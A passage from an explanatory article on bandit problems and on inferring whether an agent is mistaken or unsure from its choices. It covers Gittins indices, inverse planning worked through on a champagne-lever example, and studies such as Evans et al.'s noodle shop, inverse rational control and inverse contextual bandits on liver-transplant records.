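| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.302 | 0.249 | 4 losses |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.397 | more than 5 losses |

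An agent that starts at Beta(1, 4) has the same beliefs as a Beta(1, 1) agent after three losses, so the table covers it too. At γ = 0.9 its score is 0.302, just above the known arm, so it makes a trial that a greedy agent with the same prior would never make. An agent's choices can therefore distinguish the weak hunch from knowledge that the rate is 0.2 if it plans ahead, but not if it is greedy.

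An agent that quits after four losses could have a flat prior and a discount factor γ of 0.9, or it could be greedy with the firmer prior Beta(2.5, 2.5). An observer therefore has to know something about the agent's patience before inferring confidence from its persistence.

A fixed number of turns has much the same effect as discounting. Villar's tables imply that a Beta(1, 1) agent starting with 45 turns quits after five straight losses, when 40 turns remain and its score is 0.281. If it started with 85 turns, it would not yet have quit after those five losses, because its score would be 0.325. On the last turn, the score equals the estimated rate because the agent has no later turn in which to use what it learns. These scores give the exact best policy when one arm is known, but only an approximation, though usually a good one, when several arms are unknown and the number of turns is fixed.

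An agent's choices between two unknown arms can also show doubt. In one of Villar's examples, an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses between an arm at Beta(2, 3), which it expects to give a reward 40% of the time, and one at Beta(6, 6), which it expects to give a reward 50% of the time. It should take the first, which scores 0.673 against 0.650, because it knows less about that arm and has more to gain from learning. With 80 turns left and no discounting, the less familiar arm still scores higher. With 40 left the other arm scores very slightly higher, and on the last turn it leads by 0.5 to 0.4. An agent that picks the less familiar arm early and the better-looking one late is behaving as though it knows its estimates are uncertain, whereas an agent sure of both rates would choose the same arm throughout. Psychologists use the Horizon Task to test for this contrast between early and late choices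 in people.

*Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) reports Frank Kelly's finding that as γ approaches 1, making the agent extremely patient, the best policy approaches choosing the arm with the fewest losses so far and breaking ties by the number of wins. This could seem perverse to an onlooker, since the agent would prefer an arm with one loss and no wins to an arm with two losses and fifty wins. It would do so because it has so much time left to find out whether the first arm is better.

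### Leaving an arm and coming back

In all these examples, an agent that plans well and switches to the known arm stays there. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved this in 1956 for a fixed number of equally important turns. Clayton and Berry extend the result to arms with more varied payoffs. They describe the task as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent only has to decide when to stop trying the unknown arm.

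Pulling the known arm leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged and gives it one turn fewer to benefit from a discovery, so a trial that wasn't worth making before can't be worth making now. For the same reason, an agent that does want a trial should make it immediately. With p = 0.3 and ten turns, trying the champagne lever at once is worth 123, while taking one chocolate first and trying the lever on the second turn is worth 10 + 110 = 120. Waiting lowers the total by p(H − c) = 3, the chance of champagne multiplied by what one turn of it would have added.

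So a run of chocolates followed by a first pull of the mystery arm needs an explanation, and so does a return to an arm that the agent has dropped. Neither fits an agent with fixed beliefs, a fixed horizon and no slips. Several ordinary events would account for it:

- The agent has heard something. A friend recommended the restaurant, or the agent saw someone else get champagne.
- The horizon has grown. An agent with p = 0.05 refuses when ten turns remain but would accept if it learned that it had thirty, since the threshold is then 1/31.
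- The agent thinks that the arm may have changed since it last looked, as restaurants do when they hire a new chef.
- The pull was a slip, or the agent has forgotten why it left.

The first three imply that the agent was unsure, or at least open to correction, and the fourth implies nothing about its beliefs. A single return is weak evidence because it may be a slip. Repeated returns that begin just after the agent receives news are much harder to attribute to chance.

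Waiting can also be sensible when the stakes change from turn to turn. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved the no-return result for every pattern of discounting that they call regular. According to the lecture slides *Two Arms, One Known*, a pattern is regular if the next turn's share of all the remaining importance never falls as time passes. Equally important turns up to a fixed end meet this condition, and so does ordinary discounting. Suppose instead that the first of ten turns counts ten times as much as each of the others, because an important guest is coming to dinner. With p = 0.3, choosing chocolate throughout is worth 190 and trying the lever immediately is worth 177. Choosing chocolate on the first night and trying the lever on the second is worth 210. An observer who didn't know about the guest would see the agent refuse the lever and then try it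 for no apparent reason.

Returns are also normal when there is more than one unknown arm. With γ = 0.9, an agent might face two Beta(1, 1) arms and no good known one. If it loses once on the first arm, that arm's score falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and the agent moves to the second. Two losses there lower the second arm's score to 0.38, so the agent goes back to the first, even though its opinion of the first arm hasn't changed.

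Leaving immediately after a win is odd too. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin showed that if an arm can only win or lose and was worth pulling once, it is worth pulling again after a win. An agent that leaves after getting champagne has either made a mistake or discovered that it likes champagne less than it thought. The rule can fail when an arm has more than two possible payoffs, as an example from Clayton and Berry shows. An unknown arm is equally likely to be one that always pays 1 or one that pays 0 and 10 equally often. The known arm pays 2, and two turns remain. The agent expects 3 from the unknown arm, so it pulls. If it gets 1, it knows it has found the arm that always pays 1, and leaves. If it gets 0, it knows it has found the arm that averages 5, and stays. An observer who assumed that higher payoffs always encourage an agent to stay would mistake these correct inferences for confusion.

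### Reading the signs together

The comparison below assumes that the agent plans sensibly, that the observer knows its tastes, and that there are two arms, one with a known reward and one with a hidden reward. A mistaken agent may be too pessimistic or too optimistic about the hidden reward, and these errors lead to quite different choices.

| Pattern | Informed agent | Mistaken agent | Unsure agent |
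|---|---|---|---|
| Response to outcomes | Ignores wins and losses, which it puts down to luck | A pessimist sees none; a confident optimist responds slowly | Each loss brings it closer to quitting, and each win takes it further away |
| Quitting | Never starts on a bad arm and never leaves a good one | A pessimist never starts on a good arm; an optimist stays too long on a bad one | Quits after a losing run, later if it is patient or its prior is strong |
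| Horizon | Makes the same choice with one turn left or a hundred | Hardly responds; with p = 0.001, a pessimist needs about 1,000 turns before it will try the champagne lever | Tries the arm when many turns remain and declines when few do |
| Switching after a surprise | Goes back to its usual arm after a stray pull | A pessimist that stumbles on champagne switches for good, unless p was exactly 0 | Switches when the new evidence outweighs its prior |

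## How does an observer compute the probability that the agent is mistaken?

The patterns in the table show which explanation a run of choices favours, but not by how much. To estimate that, an observer can consider each kind of agent that could be making the choices, work out how likely that agent would have been to make them, and favour the agents for which the choices are most likely. Researchers call this inverse planning, because a planner goes from beliefs and desires to choices and the observer works in reverse. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) used it to infer beliefs and desires together, with a POMDP as the model of how the agent acts.

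### The calculation in steps

1. List the candidate agents. Each candidate has a utility for every prize, a prior over what the mystery arm holds, and a level of noise. If the observer doesn't know what the arm holds, pair each candidate with a possible content. Give every candidate a starting probability.
2. Run each candidate's beliefs forward through the history, starting from its prior and applying Bayes' rule after every outcome. This gives the belief that the candidate would have held before each choice.
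3. Work out what the candidate would have wanted to do on each turn, given that belief and the number of turns left. Then find the probability that it would have made the choice the observer saw.
4. Multiply these probabilities together.
5. Multiply the result by the candidate's starting probability, and divide by the total for all the candidates.

As a formula, this is

$$P(\theta,w\mid a_{1:n},o_{1:n})\;\propto\;P(\theta,w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid s_i,b_i,U,\alpha)\;P(o_i\mid a_i,w)$$

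Here θ is a candidate agent, made up of its utilities U, prior b₁ and noise α, and w is what the mystery arm holds. On turn i, the agent makes the choice aᵢ and gets the outcome oᵢ. Its belief just before that choice is bᵢ. The part of the situation that everyone can see is sᵢ, which here is only the number of turns left. The sign ∝ means that the formula leaves out the division in the last step.

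An observer who knows what the arm holds can drop the last factor, because it is then equal for every candidate. That leaves the version in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, apart from small differences in notation. The observer never has to guess the later beliefs b₂, b₃ and so on, because the prior and the outcomes determine them all. (This does require knowing how the agent learns. A forgetful agent would end up with different beliefs after the same history.)

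The observer computes the probability that the agent is mistaken by adding up the final probabilities of all the candidates in which the agent is confident of something false. The observer has to choose the threshold for counting the agent as confident.

### Ten refusals

This calculation uses the running example with c = 10, H = 20 and T = 10. To keep the arithmetic short, it replaces the softmax rule with a fixed error rate. On each turn, the agent does what it thinks best with probability 0.95 and the opposite with probability 0.05. The observer knows that the agent values champagne at 20, and sees which lever it pulls but not what comes out. The table gives the probability of each of two histories for four candidates.

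| Candidate | Agent's p | Mystery arm | Ten refusals | Four refusals, then six pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the arm is empty | 0 | empty | 0.60 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mistaken | 0.001 | champagne | 0.60 | 0.032 |
| Unsure | 0.3 | champagne | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Knows about the champagne | 1 | champagne | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The agent that knows the arm is empty and the mistaken agent both want chocolate on every turn, so each has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of refusing ten times. The unsure agent wants to try the arm as long as three or more turns remain, so its first eight refusals would have been slips and its last two deliberate. The probability of that is 0.05⁸ × 0.95², about 17 billion times lower than 0.60. The agent that knows about the champagne would have had to slip ten times in a row.

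If the observer starts by giving each of the four candidates a probability of 25%, then after ten refusals the first two have a probability of almost exactly 50% each and the other two have a probability of almost zero.

Even if an observer rules out p = 0.3, the agent may still be unsure. An unsure agent with p = 0.05 also refuses on every turn, because 0.05 is below the trial threshold of 1/11, so its ten refusals also have a probability of 0.60.

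### One slip in round 5

Now suppose the agent takes chocolate four times, pulls the mystery arm in round 5, and stays with it for the remaining five rounds.

If the agent knew that the arm was empty, the pull in round 5 was a slip and so was every pull after it. The probability of this history is 0.95⁴ × 0.05⁶. If the agent was mistaken, round 5 was still a slip, but it turned up champagne, and from then on the agent wanted to stay. That gives 0.95⁴ × 0.05 × 0.95⁵. Dividing the second figure by the first cancels the four refusals and the slip, leaving

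$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{5}=19^5\approx 2.5\text{ million}$$

All of this evidence comes from what the agent did after the slip. Each extra round on the mystery arm multiplies the odds by 19. An observer who began by thinking the agent three times as likely to be informed as mistaken now has odds of about 825,000 to 1 that it was mistaken. The later choices are evidence about what the agent believed earlier, since it stopped being mistaken in round 5.

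The four refusals distinguish the mistaken agent from the candidates that would have wanted the mystery arm from the start. An agent with p = 0.3 would have had to slip four times, while the mistaken agent slipped only once, so the p = 0.3 agent is 19³, or about 6,900, times less likely. The agent that always knew about the champagne is equally unlikely. If the candidates start with equal probabilities, the probability that the agent is mistaken is 99.97%.

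This result assumes that the mistaken agent gave champagne a probability above zero, however small, so that a single glass could change its mind. An agent that kept p at exactly zero would want to go back to chocolate. Its choices would then be just as unlikely as those of the agent that knew the arm was empty, and the ratio would be 1 instead of 2.5 million.

The history still can't separate a mistaken agent from a mildly unsure one, because every p between zero and 1/11 makes it equally likely.

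### When the observer cannot see the outcomes

In the last example, it was easy to work without seeing the outcomes, because the contents of the arm determined what came out. When an arm pays at random, the agent's beliefs depend on results that the observer missed. The observer then has to consider every series of outcomes that the agent might have seen, and average over them:

$$P(a_{1:n}\mid\theta,w)=\sum_{o_{1:n}}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid s_i,b_i,U,\alpha)\;P(o_i\mid a_i,w)$$

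In the earlier example of incomplete learning, a good mystery arm gives champagne three times in four, a bad one never does, and the agent stays only if its first pull gives champagne. The agent has a 5% slip rate, and the observer sees it pull once and then return to chocolate.

If the arm is bad, the agent got nothing, and it returns with probability 0.95. If the arm is good, the agent either got champagne and returned by mistake, with probability 0.75 × 0.05, or got nothing and returned on purpose, with probability 0.25 × 0.95, for a total of 0.275. Seeing the agent return therefore multiplies the odds that the arm is bad by about 3.5. Seeing the empty pull itself would have multiplied them by 4. The observer loses little information by not seeing the outcome, because the agent's return is strong evidence that it got nothing.

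Longer histories take more computation. If an arm can only win or lose, each unseen outcome doubles the number of possible histories, so twenty pulls produce over a million. But many of these histories lead to the same belief. If the agent has a Beta prior, its belief depends only on how many times it has won and lost, so after twenty pulls it can hold only 21 different beliefs. The observer can keep one running probability for each belief and update them all after every turn. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state (here the belief) changes step by step and affects what is observed (here the choices). When there are too many possible beliefs to track, the observer can average over a random sample of histories.

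### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the full calculation in 2016. Their agent walks through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. It can choose between two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. The observer sees the agent's route and has to explain it.

Candidate agents differ in whether they foresee that they will give in when a tempting shop is close, as well as in the beliefs, utilities, noise and discounting mentioned earlier. Evans and colleagues gave every value within a fixed range the same starting probability and treated these features as independent. They then divided each range into a grid and calculated the probability of every combination of values.

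In one episode, the agent takes a long way round to the vegetarian cafe, although a shorter route leads past a donut shop. It may have been avoiding the donuts or choosing its steps somewhat randomly. Evans and colleagues then add that the noodle shop is closed and that the agent may not know this. This allows a third explanation, that the agent set out for noodles, found the shop closed, and went on to the cafe.

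This explanation needs both a belief and a liking. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, its route is most plausible when it also likes noodles a lot. If it didn't think the shop was open, how much it likes noodles doesn't affect the route's plausibility. The observer therefore computes a joint probability for belief and liking, in which a strong belief that the shop is open goes together with a strong liking for noodles. An observer who later learned that the agent loves noodles could then use the joint probability to become more confident that the agent hadn't known about the closure.

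The agent's mistake here is optimistic, so its route contains evidence of it, much as a wasted pull reveals that an agent wrongly expected champagne.

To see whether the calculation matched people's intuitions, Evans and colleagues showed 40 people the long route and 31 others a route that ended at the more distant of the two donut shops. They didn't tell the participants what the agent liked or whether its beliefs were accurate. The participants wrote explanations, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". One participant wrote that the man had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the vegetarian cafe. In the calculation, the agent had a false belief if it gave the closed noodle shop more than an 85% chance of being open, or the nearer donut shop less than a 15% chance.

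For both routes, the three explanations that scored highest in the model were also the three that people gave most often. Explanations based on false beliefs or preferences did better than those based on temptation. Evans and colleagues explain that temptation produces these routes only if the agent's utilities fall within a narrow range, so it fits fewer of the candidates.

People's explanations differed when they knew more. In another experiment, 120 participants learned that the agent had accurate knowledge and saw it go to the vegetarian cafe twice before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The calculation predicts this, because the extra information rules out the candidates with false beliefs and makes it more likely that the agent likes the cafe.

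These results are encouraging, but the test is fairly coarse. It has only four categories, one of them a catch-all, so agreement on the top three isn't very demanding. The experiment also compares the model with human judges, who may be wrong, rather than with an agent whose real beliefs are known. Evans and colleagues called for alternatives to human judgement as a standard, and for tests in more realistic settings. Their later online book adds agents that look only a few steps ahead to the list of candidates.

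### A forager with wrong assumptions

The agent outside the noodle shop is wrong about a single fact and can correct the mistake by looking at the door. An agent can also be wrong about how its world works. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed a method for inferring this kind of error. They assume that an animal acts sensibly given its beliefs about the task, which may be inaccurate, and look for the beliefs that best explain what it does.

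Their test used a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random, and a coloured light on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest at a place in the middle. Food is worth 1, pressing the button costs 0.3, each step of travel costs 0.2, and resting is worth 0.2. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave the animal wrong assumptions about the boxes:

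| Chance per time step | Truth | Animal's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The animal thinks that food comes and goes faster than it does, and that the colours are slightly more informative than they are.

Looking inside a box corrects these errors only temporarily. When the animal empties box 1, it knows that the box is empty, but its belief then starts to drift again. Without information from the colours, five steps later it would put the chance of new food at about 55%, when the true figure is 50%. After ten steps it would be slightly too pessimistic, at 65% instead of 67%. One surprise is enough to correct the mistaken agent with the champagne lever, but this animal can keep making small errors for as long as its assumptions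 about the rates stay the same.

The observer in this study sees the animal's actions, the colours and the food it obtains, but not its beliefs, assumptions or costs. Wu and colleagues divided the possible beliefs about each box into a limited number of levels, reasoning that an animal probably can't tell 70% confidence from 80%. They then treated the belief as the hidden part of a hidden Markov model and fitted the rest by a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

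- Starting from a guess at the animal's assumptions and costs, work out how probable each belief was at each moment.
- Using those probabilities, adjust the assumptions and costs so that they explain the behaviour better.

Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, until the procedure converges. It may converge to a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

After 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the estimated assumptions and costs were close to the ones Wu and colleagues had built in. They attributed the remaining differences to the limited data. They show the comparison in a graph but don't give an average error. The inferred beliefs also correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs from moment to moment.

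As a further check, they simulated a second animal with the estimated settings. It roughly matched the original in how often it chose each action, how much time it spent in each place, and how long it waited between button presses. The fitted model therefore reproduces the behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the beliefs are right, since agents with different beliefs can behave alike. For example, an animal that expects food more often has a reason to open the boxes more often, but a higher penalty for pressing the button can cancel this out. The direct comparison with the built-in settings is more convincing, but it is possible only because the original animal was also simulated.

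The procedure also returns a single best-fitting agent, whereas Evans and colleagues calculated a probability for every candidate on their grid. To compute the chance that an animal is mistaken, an observer needs to know how well the other candidates fit too.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a task in which a simulated animal sees a "firefly" blink briefly on the ground and has to steer to where it was, judging its own movement from the flow of the ground beneath it. The observer sees where the animal goes but not the noise in its senses, so both the animal's observations and its beliefs are hidden. An earlier paper with the same title (2019) had already defined the problem so that the observer could see all, some or none of what the agent senses.

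Kwon and colleagues dealt with the hidden observations by sampling 50 possible histories at each stage and averaging over them. They also reduced the computation needed to consider many candidates. Normally the observer has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate, because each one would plan differently. Kwon and colleagues instead trained neural networks that take an agent's assumptions as input and produce the action that agent would choose, so the same networks cover a whole family of candidates. From 500 simulated trips of about 5 to 15 time points each, they recovered settings that closely matched the true ones.

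In both of these studies, the simulated animal belonged to the family of agents that the researchers were searching. This is a reasonable first test, because a method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work elsewhere. But it shows only that the calculation can find the right agent when that agent is in the family, and a real animal might not be.

### How much depends on the observer's starting assumptions

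How much the starting probabilities matter depends on the history. After the slip in round 5, an observer would still favour the informed agent only if they had started out thinking it more than 2.5 million times as likely as the mistaken one. After ten refusals, which agent the observer favours depends entirely on the starting probabilities.

Two observers can both try to start out neutral, see the same choices, and still reach different answers because they space the possible values of p differently. Suppose an observer wants to know, after ten refusals, how likely it is that the agent gives champagne less than a 1% chance. If all values of p between 0 and 1 start out equally likely, the answer is about 11%, because the refusals leave p spread almost evenly between 0 and 1/11. Another observer might use the spacing in slides by Evans and colleagues, who plot the belief that the noodle shop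 is open at six values from 0.0067 to 1, each about 2.7 times the one before. If those six values of p start out equally likely, three remain plausible after the refusals and one of the three is below 1%, so the answer is one third.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed slip rate. At a rate of 5%, staying on the mystery arm for five rounds changes the odds by a factor of 2.5 million. At 20%, the factor is only 4⁵, or 1,024. The observer may also allow for an agent that picks levers at random, which would produce any particular series of ten choices with probability 1 in 1,024. The mistaken agent would be only about 32 times as likely as the random agent to have produced the observed series.

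Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that slips are independent, but an agent that is distracted on one turn may still be distracted on the next. If lasting distraction gives an agent that knows the arm is empty about a 1% chance of staying on it for five rounds, the factor falls from 2.5 million to about 78. That is still good evidence that the agent was mistaken, but an observer who was initially confident that the agent knew the arm was empty could reasonably remain unconvinced.

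Evans and colleagues found similar effects in their restaurant example, in which an agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. Allowing for temptation, they calculated a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. This probability rose when they assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy agents. When they left temptation out of the model, they found it more likely that the agent preferred the donut shop, and attributed its visit to the cafe to noise.

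The observer cannot infer a candidate that it left out, however well that candidate would have fitted the agent's choices. If the observer of the champagne lever had not considered the mistaken agent, it would have concluded from the slip in round 5 and the pulls that followed that the agent either had p = 0.3 or knew about the champagne all along, with a probability of almost 50% each. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method could detect quite strange errors, such as an animal's superstition that two unrelated food sources are linked, but only if the observer includes an animal with that superstition among the candidates.

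The observer can at least look for signs that a candidate explanation is missing. Under both remaining explanations, the agent slipped four times in ten turns, which an agent with a 5% slip rate does in only about one game in a thousand. When the history is this improbable under even the best candidate, the observer has good reason to add more candidates before trusting the percentages.

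## What if the observer does not know the true payoff either?

To judge whether an agent's belief is mistaken, an observer must compare it with the true payoff, and an observer who sees only lever pulls has to infer both. Watching the agent while it is still learning helps, because its early choices reflect its prior and its later ones reflect what it has learned about the payoff.

Suppose the observer thinks that the mystery lever is as likely to hold champagne as nothing, and knows that the agent values champagne at 20. The agent plans well and has ten turns. If it never slips, the observer can see only three histories:

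| First choice | Other nine choices | Agent's p at the start | What the lever gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery arm | Mystery arm | above 1/11 | champagne |
| Mystery arm | Chocolate | above 1/11 | nothing |
| Chocolate | Chocolate | below 1/11 | unknown |

Even if the agent slips 5% of the time, the second history remains strong evidence that the lever is empty, though the observer never sees what it gives. An agent that had found champagne would have gone back to chocolate nine times only by slipping nine times in a row, so the odds that the lever is empty rise by a factor of 19⁹, or about 320 billion.

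### The inverse bandit problem

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse bandit problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A bandit has N arms whose payoffs depend on unknown parameters θ, with a prior over θ. The agent sees its rewards and follows a strategy that gives the probability of each possible next pull based on its past pulls and rewards. The observer knows this strategy but has to recover θ from the pulls alone.

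An observer can draw quite different conclusions from the same pulls, depending on the agent's strategy. Suppose four arms, A to D, each pay 1 or 0, and every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The agent pulls A, A, B, C, C. If it follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule, it repeats any pull that paid and otherwise switches to another arm at random. The observer can then infer that A won and then lost, that B lost, and that C won the first time. The estimated payout rates are 0.50 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.50 for D, which the agent never tried.

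Suppose an observer thinks the agent knew the best arm all along but picked at random one time in ten. This observer treats each of the same five pulls as evidence that the pulled arm is the best, which gives about 0.60 for A and C and 0.40 for B and D. The observer misses the difference between A and C, and rates D lower only because the agent had not yet tried it.

Chan and colleagues measured this loss in simulations with four such arms and five pulls. They scored an observer by the logarithm of the probability density its final answer gave to the true rates. The uniform prior scores 0, so an observer with a negative score would have scored higher by ignoring the choices.

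| Agent's strategy | How it chooses | Observer knows the strategy | Observer assumes an informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats a win, leaves after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Gittins index | Pulls the arm with the highest index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| ε-greedy | Pulls the best arm so far, with occasional random pulls | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | Favours arms that could plausibly be good, with softmax noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
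| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible rate for each arm from its beliefs and pulls the highest | 0.02 | −0.23 |

Treating the learner as informed cost the observer something in every row, and in three of the five it left the observer worse off than before. But knowing the right strategy was hardly any use against the last two agents, whose first few pulls are close to random. (An agent that really was informed scored 1.55, more than any of the learners.)

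Win-stay-lose-shift comes out on top although it is a poor way to play, since it goes on spending a fixed share of its pulls on worse arms forever. It is easy to read because each pair of successive pulls encodes the reward in between exactly. Chan and colleagues also proved a bound on how much any strategy has to reveal. To name the best of N equally likely arms with an error rate of at most f, an observer needs pulls that carry at least

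$$(1-f)\log_2 N-1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 5% error rate, this comes to 0.9 bits. The pulls can get that information only from the rewards the agent has seen, so a strategy that ignores its rewards tells the observer nothing, however many pulls it makes.

The agents here are simple programs, and the observer knows exactly which program is running, which nobody knows about a person. The paper mainly studied a robot that chooses arms on the person's behalf, and there too, mistaking a learner for an informed agent usually did harm. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, points out that inverse reinforcement learning, despite its name, starts from optimal behaviour and not from the learning that led to it, so the inverse bandit is closer to a real inversion of reinforcement learning.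 Chan also says that hardly anyone in AI safety built on the paper. Chan thinks that formal models of this family were too hard to apply to large systems, and that cutting the project down to bandits removed much of what had made it interesting.

### How exploration reveals the size of the gap

How soon an agent gives up on an arm shows roughly how bad the arm is. An agent needs only a few pulls to see that an arm is terrible, but many to see that it is slightly worse than another. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) turned this into a method with a guarantee.

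Their simplest agent uses successive elimination. It pulls every remaining arm in turn and keeps an average for each, with payoffs between 0 and 1. After n pulls of each arm, it attaches a margin of error to every average,

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

where T is the total number of turns. It drops an arm once that arm's average falls more than 2C below the best one. Just before the drop the difference was smaller than 2C and just after it was larger, so the observer estimates the gap between the arms as 2C at the last pull. With 10,000 turns, an arm that the agent drops after 200 pulls is about 0.61 worse than the best, and one that it drops after 800 pulls is about 0.30 worse.

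A similar argument works for an agent that always pulls the arm with the highest average plus margin of error. It may return to a bad arm now and then, but each time it switches, the two arms' margins must differ by roughly as much as their averages. The observer uses this relation at the last such switch.

Strictly speaking, the drop reveals the gap between the agent's own averages, which is a fact about what the agent believes. It reveals the true gap only because the agent has by then pulled both arms many times and its averages have settled near the truth. That second step is where most of the error comes from. If the agent is expected to pull a bad arm n times, the observer's average error is at most a constant times

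$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n\sqrt{K})}{n}}$$

where K is the number of arms. No method can guarantee an error below one sixteenth of 1/√n, so this is close to the best possible. It is also close to what the observer could have achieved by seeing the rewards and averaging them.

However, a good agent rarely pulls bad arms. Under the usual efficient strategies, n grows only with the logarithm of T, so going from a thousand turns to a million doubles the pulls of a bad arm and cuts the error by about 30%. With two arms, Guo and colleagues express the trade-off in terms of regret, the total reward the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. The observer's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the regret. The observer therefore learns most from agents that lose the most reward by exploring, provided that they respond to what they find.

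Exploration doesn't help the observer if the agent explores the same way regardless of the rewards it sees. Suppose an agent pulls arms at random for the first 100 of its 1,000 turns and then commits to the arm with the best average. Its regret may be fairly low, but it would have stopped exploring at turn 100 whatever it had found, so the observer learns which arm it preferred but not by how much.

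The observer can turn gaps into payoffs only by knowing what the best arm pays, because adding 0.1 to every payoff would change none of the agent's choices. For example, if the agent settles on an arm known to pay 0.8 on average, the observer can infer that the arm it dropped after 800 pulls pays about 0.5. The observer must also know the agent's strategy and how wide it sets its margins. If the width is unknown, the observer can still tell that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another, which is often enough.

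Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of battery charging, built partly from real experiments. Each arm was a way of charging the battery, and the payoff was how long the battery lasted. With 20 arms, the estimates improved as the record of choices grew. This is a favourable case because an engineer who ran the search with a standard algorithm knows exactly which algorithm made the choices.

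When arms share features, an observer can learn about arms that the agent has hardly tried. In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024), Guha, James and colleagues extended the approach to payoffs that are a weighted sum of an arm's features. They recover the weights from a single run, using arms that the agent eliminated late, because it had measured those best. In a test on film ratings, they estimated a user's tastes from the films that a recommender system chose. Such an estimate could in principle apply to films the system never offered. Their proof requires a known elimination strategy and a set of arms varied enough to separate the weights.

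### The true reward and the path of beliefs

So far, the observer has estimated only the payoffs. To tell when an agent was mistaken, the observer also needs to know what the agent believed at each moment. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) aims to estimate both. In a contextual bandit, each turn brings new information about the options, such as the age and blood test results of every patient waiting for an organ. The payoff depends on those features through a set of weights that the agent has to learn. The observer sees the features and the choices, but not the rewards or the agent's beliefs.

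Hüyük and colleagues separate the true weights, which describe what the agent ought to pursue, from the agent's beliefs about those weights over time, which describe what it appears to pursue. The beliefs may start far from the true weights and converge to them later, or never converge. Researchers studying learning agents had previously looked only for the true weights, which are enough for doing the task well but not for understanding the agent.

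Their first algorithm assumes that the agent learns by Bayes' rule. Like the procedure that Wu and colleagues used on the forager, it alternates between filling in what is hidden, here the rewards and the resulting path of beliefs, and improving a guess about the true weights and the agent's first belief. It samples rewards that fit both the current guess and the choices that came afterwards, so the observer can learn about an earlier reward from a later choice. A second algorithm drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs tend to change gradually. It is more flexible, but it can't estimate the true weights because it no longer connects beliefs to rewards.

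The paper tests both methods on simulated agents that match real patients and organs, so the true weights and beliefs are known. The table gives the average error over five runs for three of the seven agents. The baseline is Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, which assumes the agent is informed throughout.

| Simulated agent | Belief error: informed-agent IRL | Belief error: Bayes' rule | Belief error: gradual change | Truth error: informed-agent IRL | Truth error: Bayes' rule |
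|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by Bayes' rule | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| Learns the truth all at once | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.251 | 0.246 |

Each algorithm inferred beliefs best when its assumption about learning roughly held, though the one that assumes gradual learning also handled an agent that changed its mind suddenly. For the forgetful agent, neither did much better than assuming that the agent was informed.

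They then applied the gradual-change version to American records of patients registered for liver transplants between 1995 and 2020. In 2000, two blood measures, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), were the least important of eight features. Their importance rose over the following years, fell somewhat towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. This fits the history of the transplant rules well. A severity score that relies heavily on both measures came into use in 2002. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions for conditions such as liver cancer, which the score doesn't capture, and in 2015 a cap limited those exceptions. The algorithm had no information about these events. Bilirubin, which is also part of the score, became more important only from 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues can only suggest explanations for the delay.

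This version's result is harder to interpret as a history of beliefs, because a new allocation rule changes who gets a liver even if no doctor changes their mind about who would benefit. Hüyük and colleagues describe the result as an account of how the agent is effectively behaving, not of its real intentions. This version also can't show whether the doctors were getting closer to the true payoff, because it doesn't estimate that payoff.

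### Settling for the belief, or for the best choice

Some recent work aims at only one of the two unknowns. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover the gaps that the agent believes in, whether or not they are right. Their agent chooses at random, with probabilities that follow from its beliefs:

$$q_a=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

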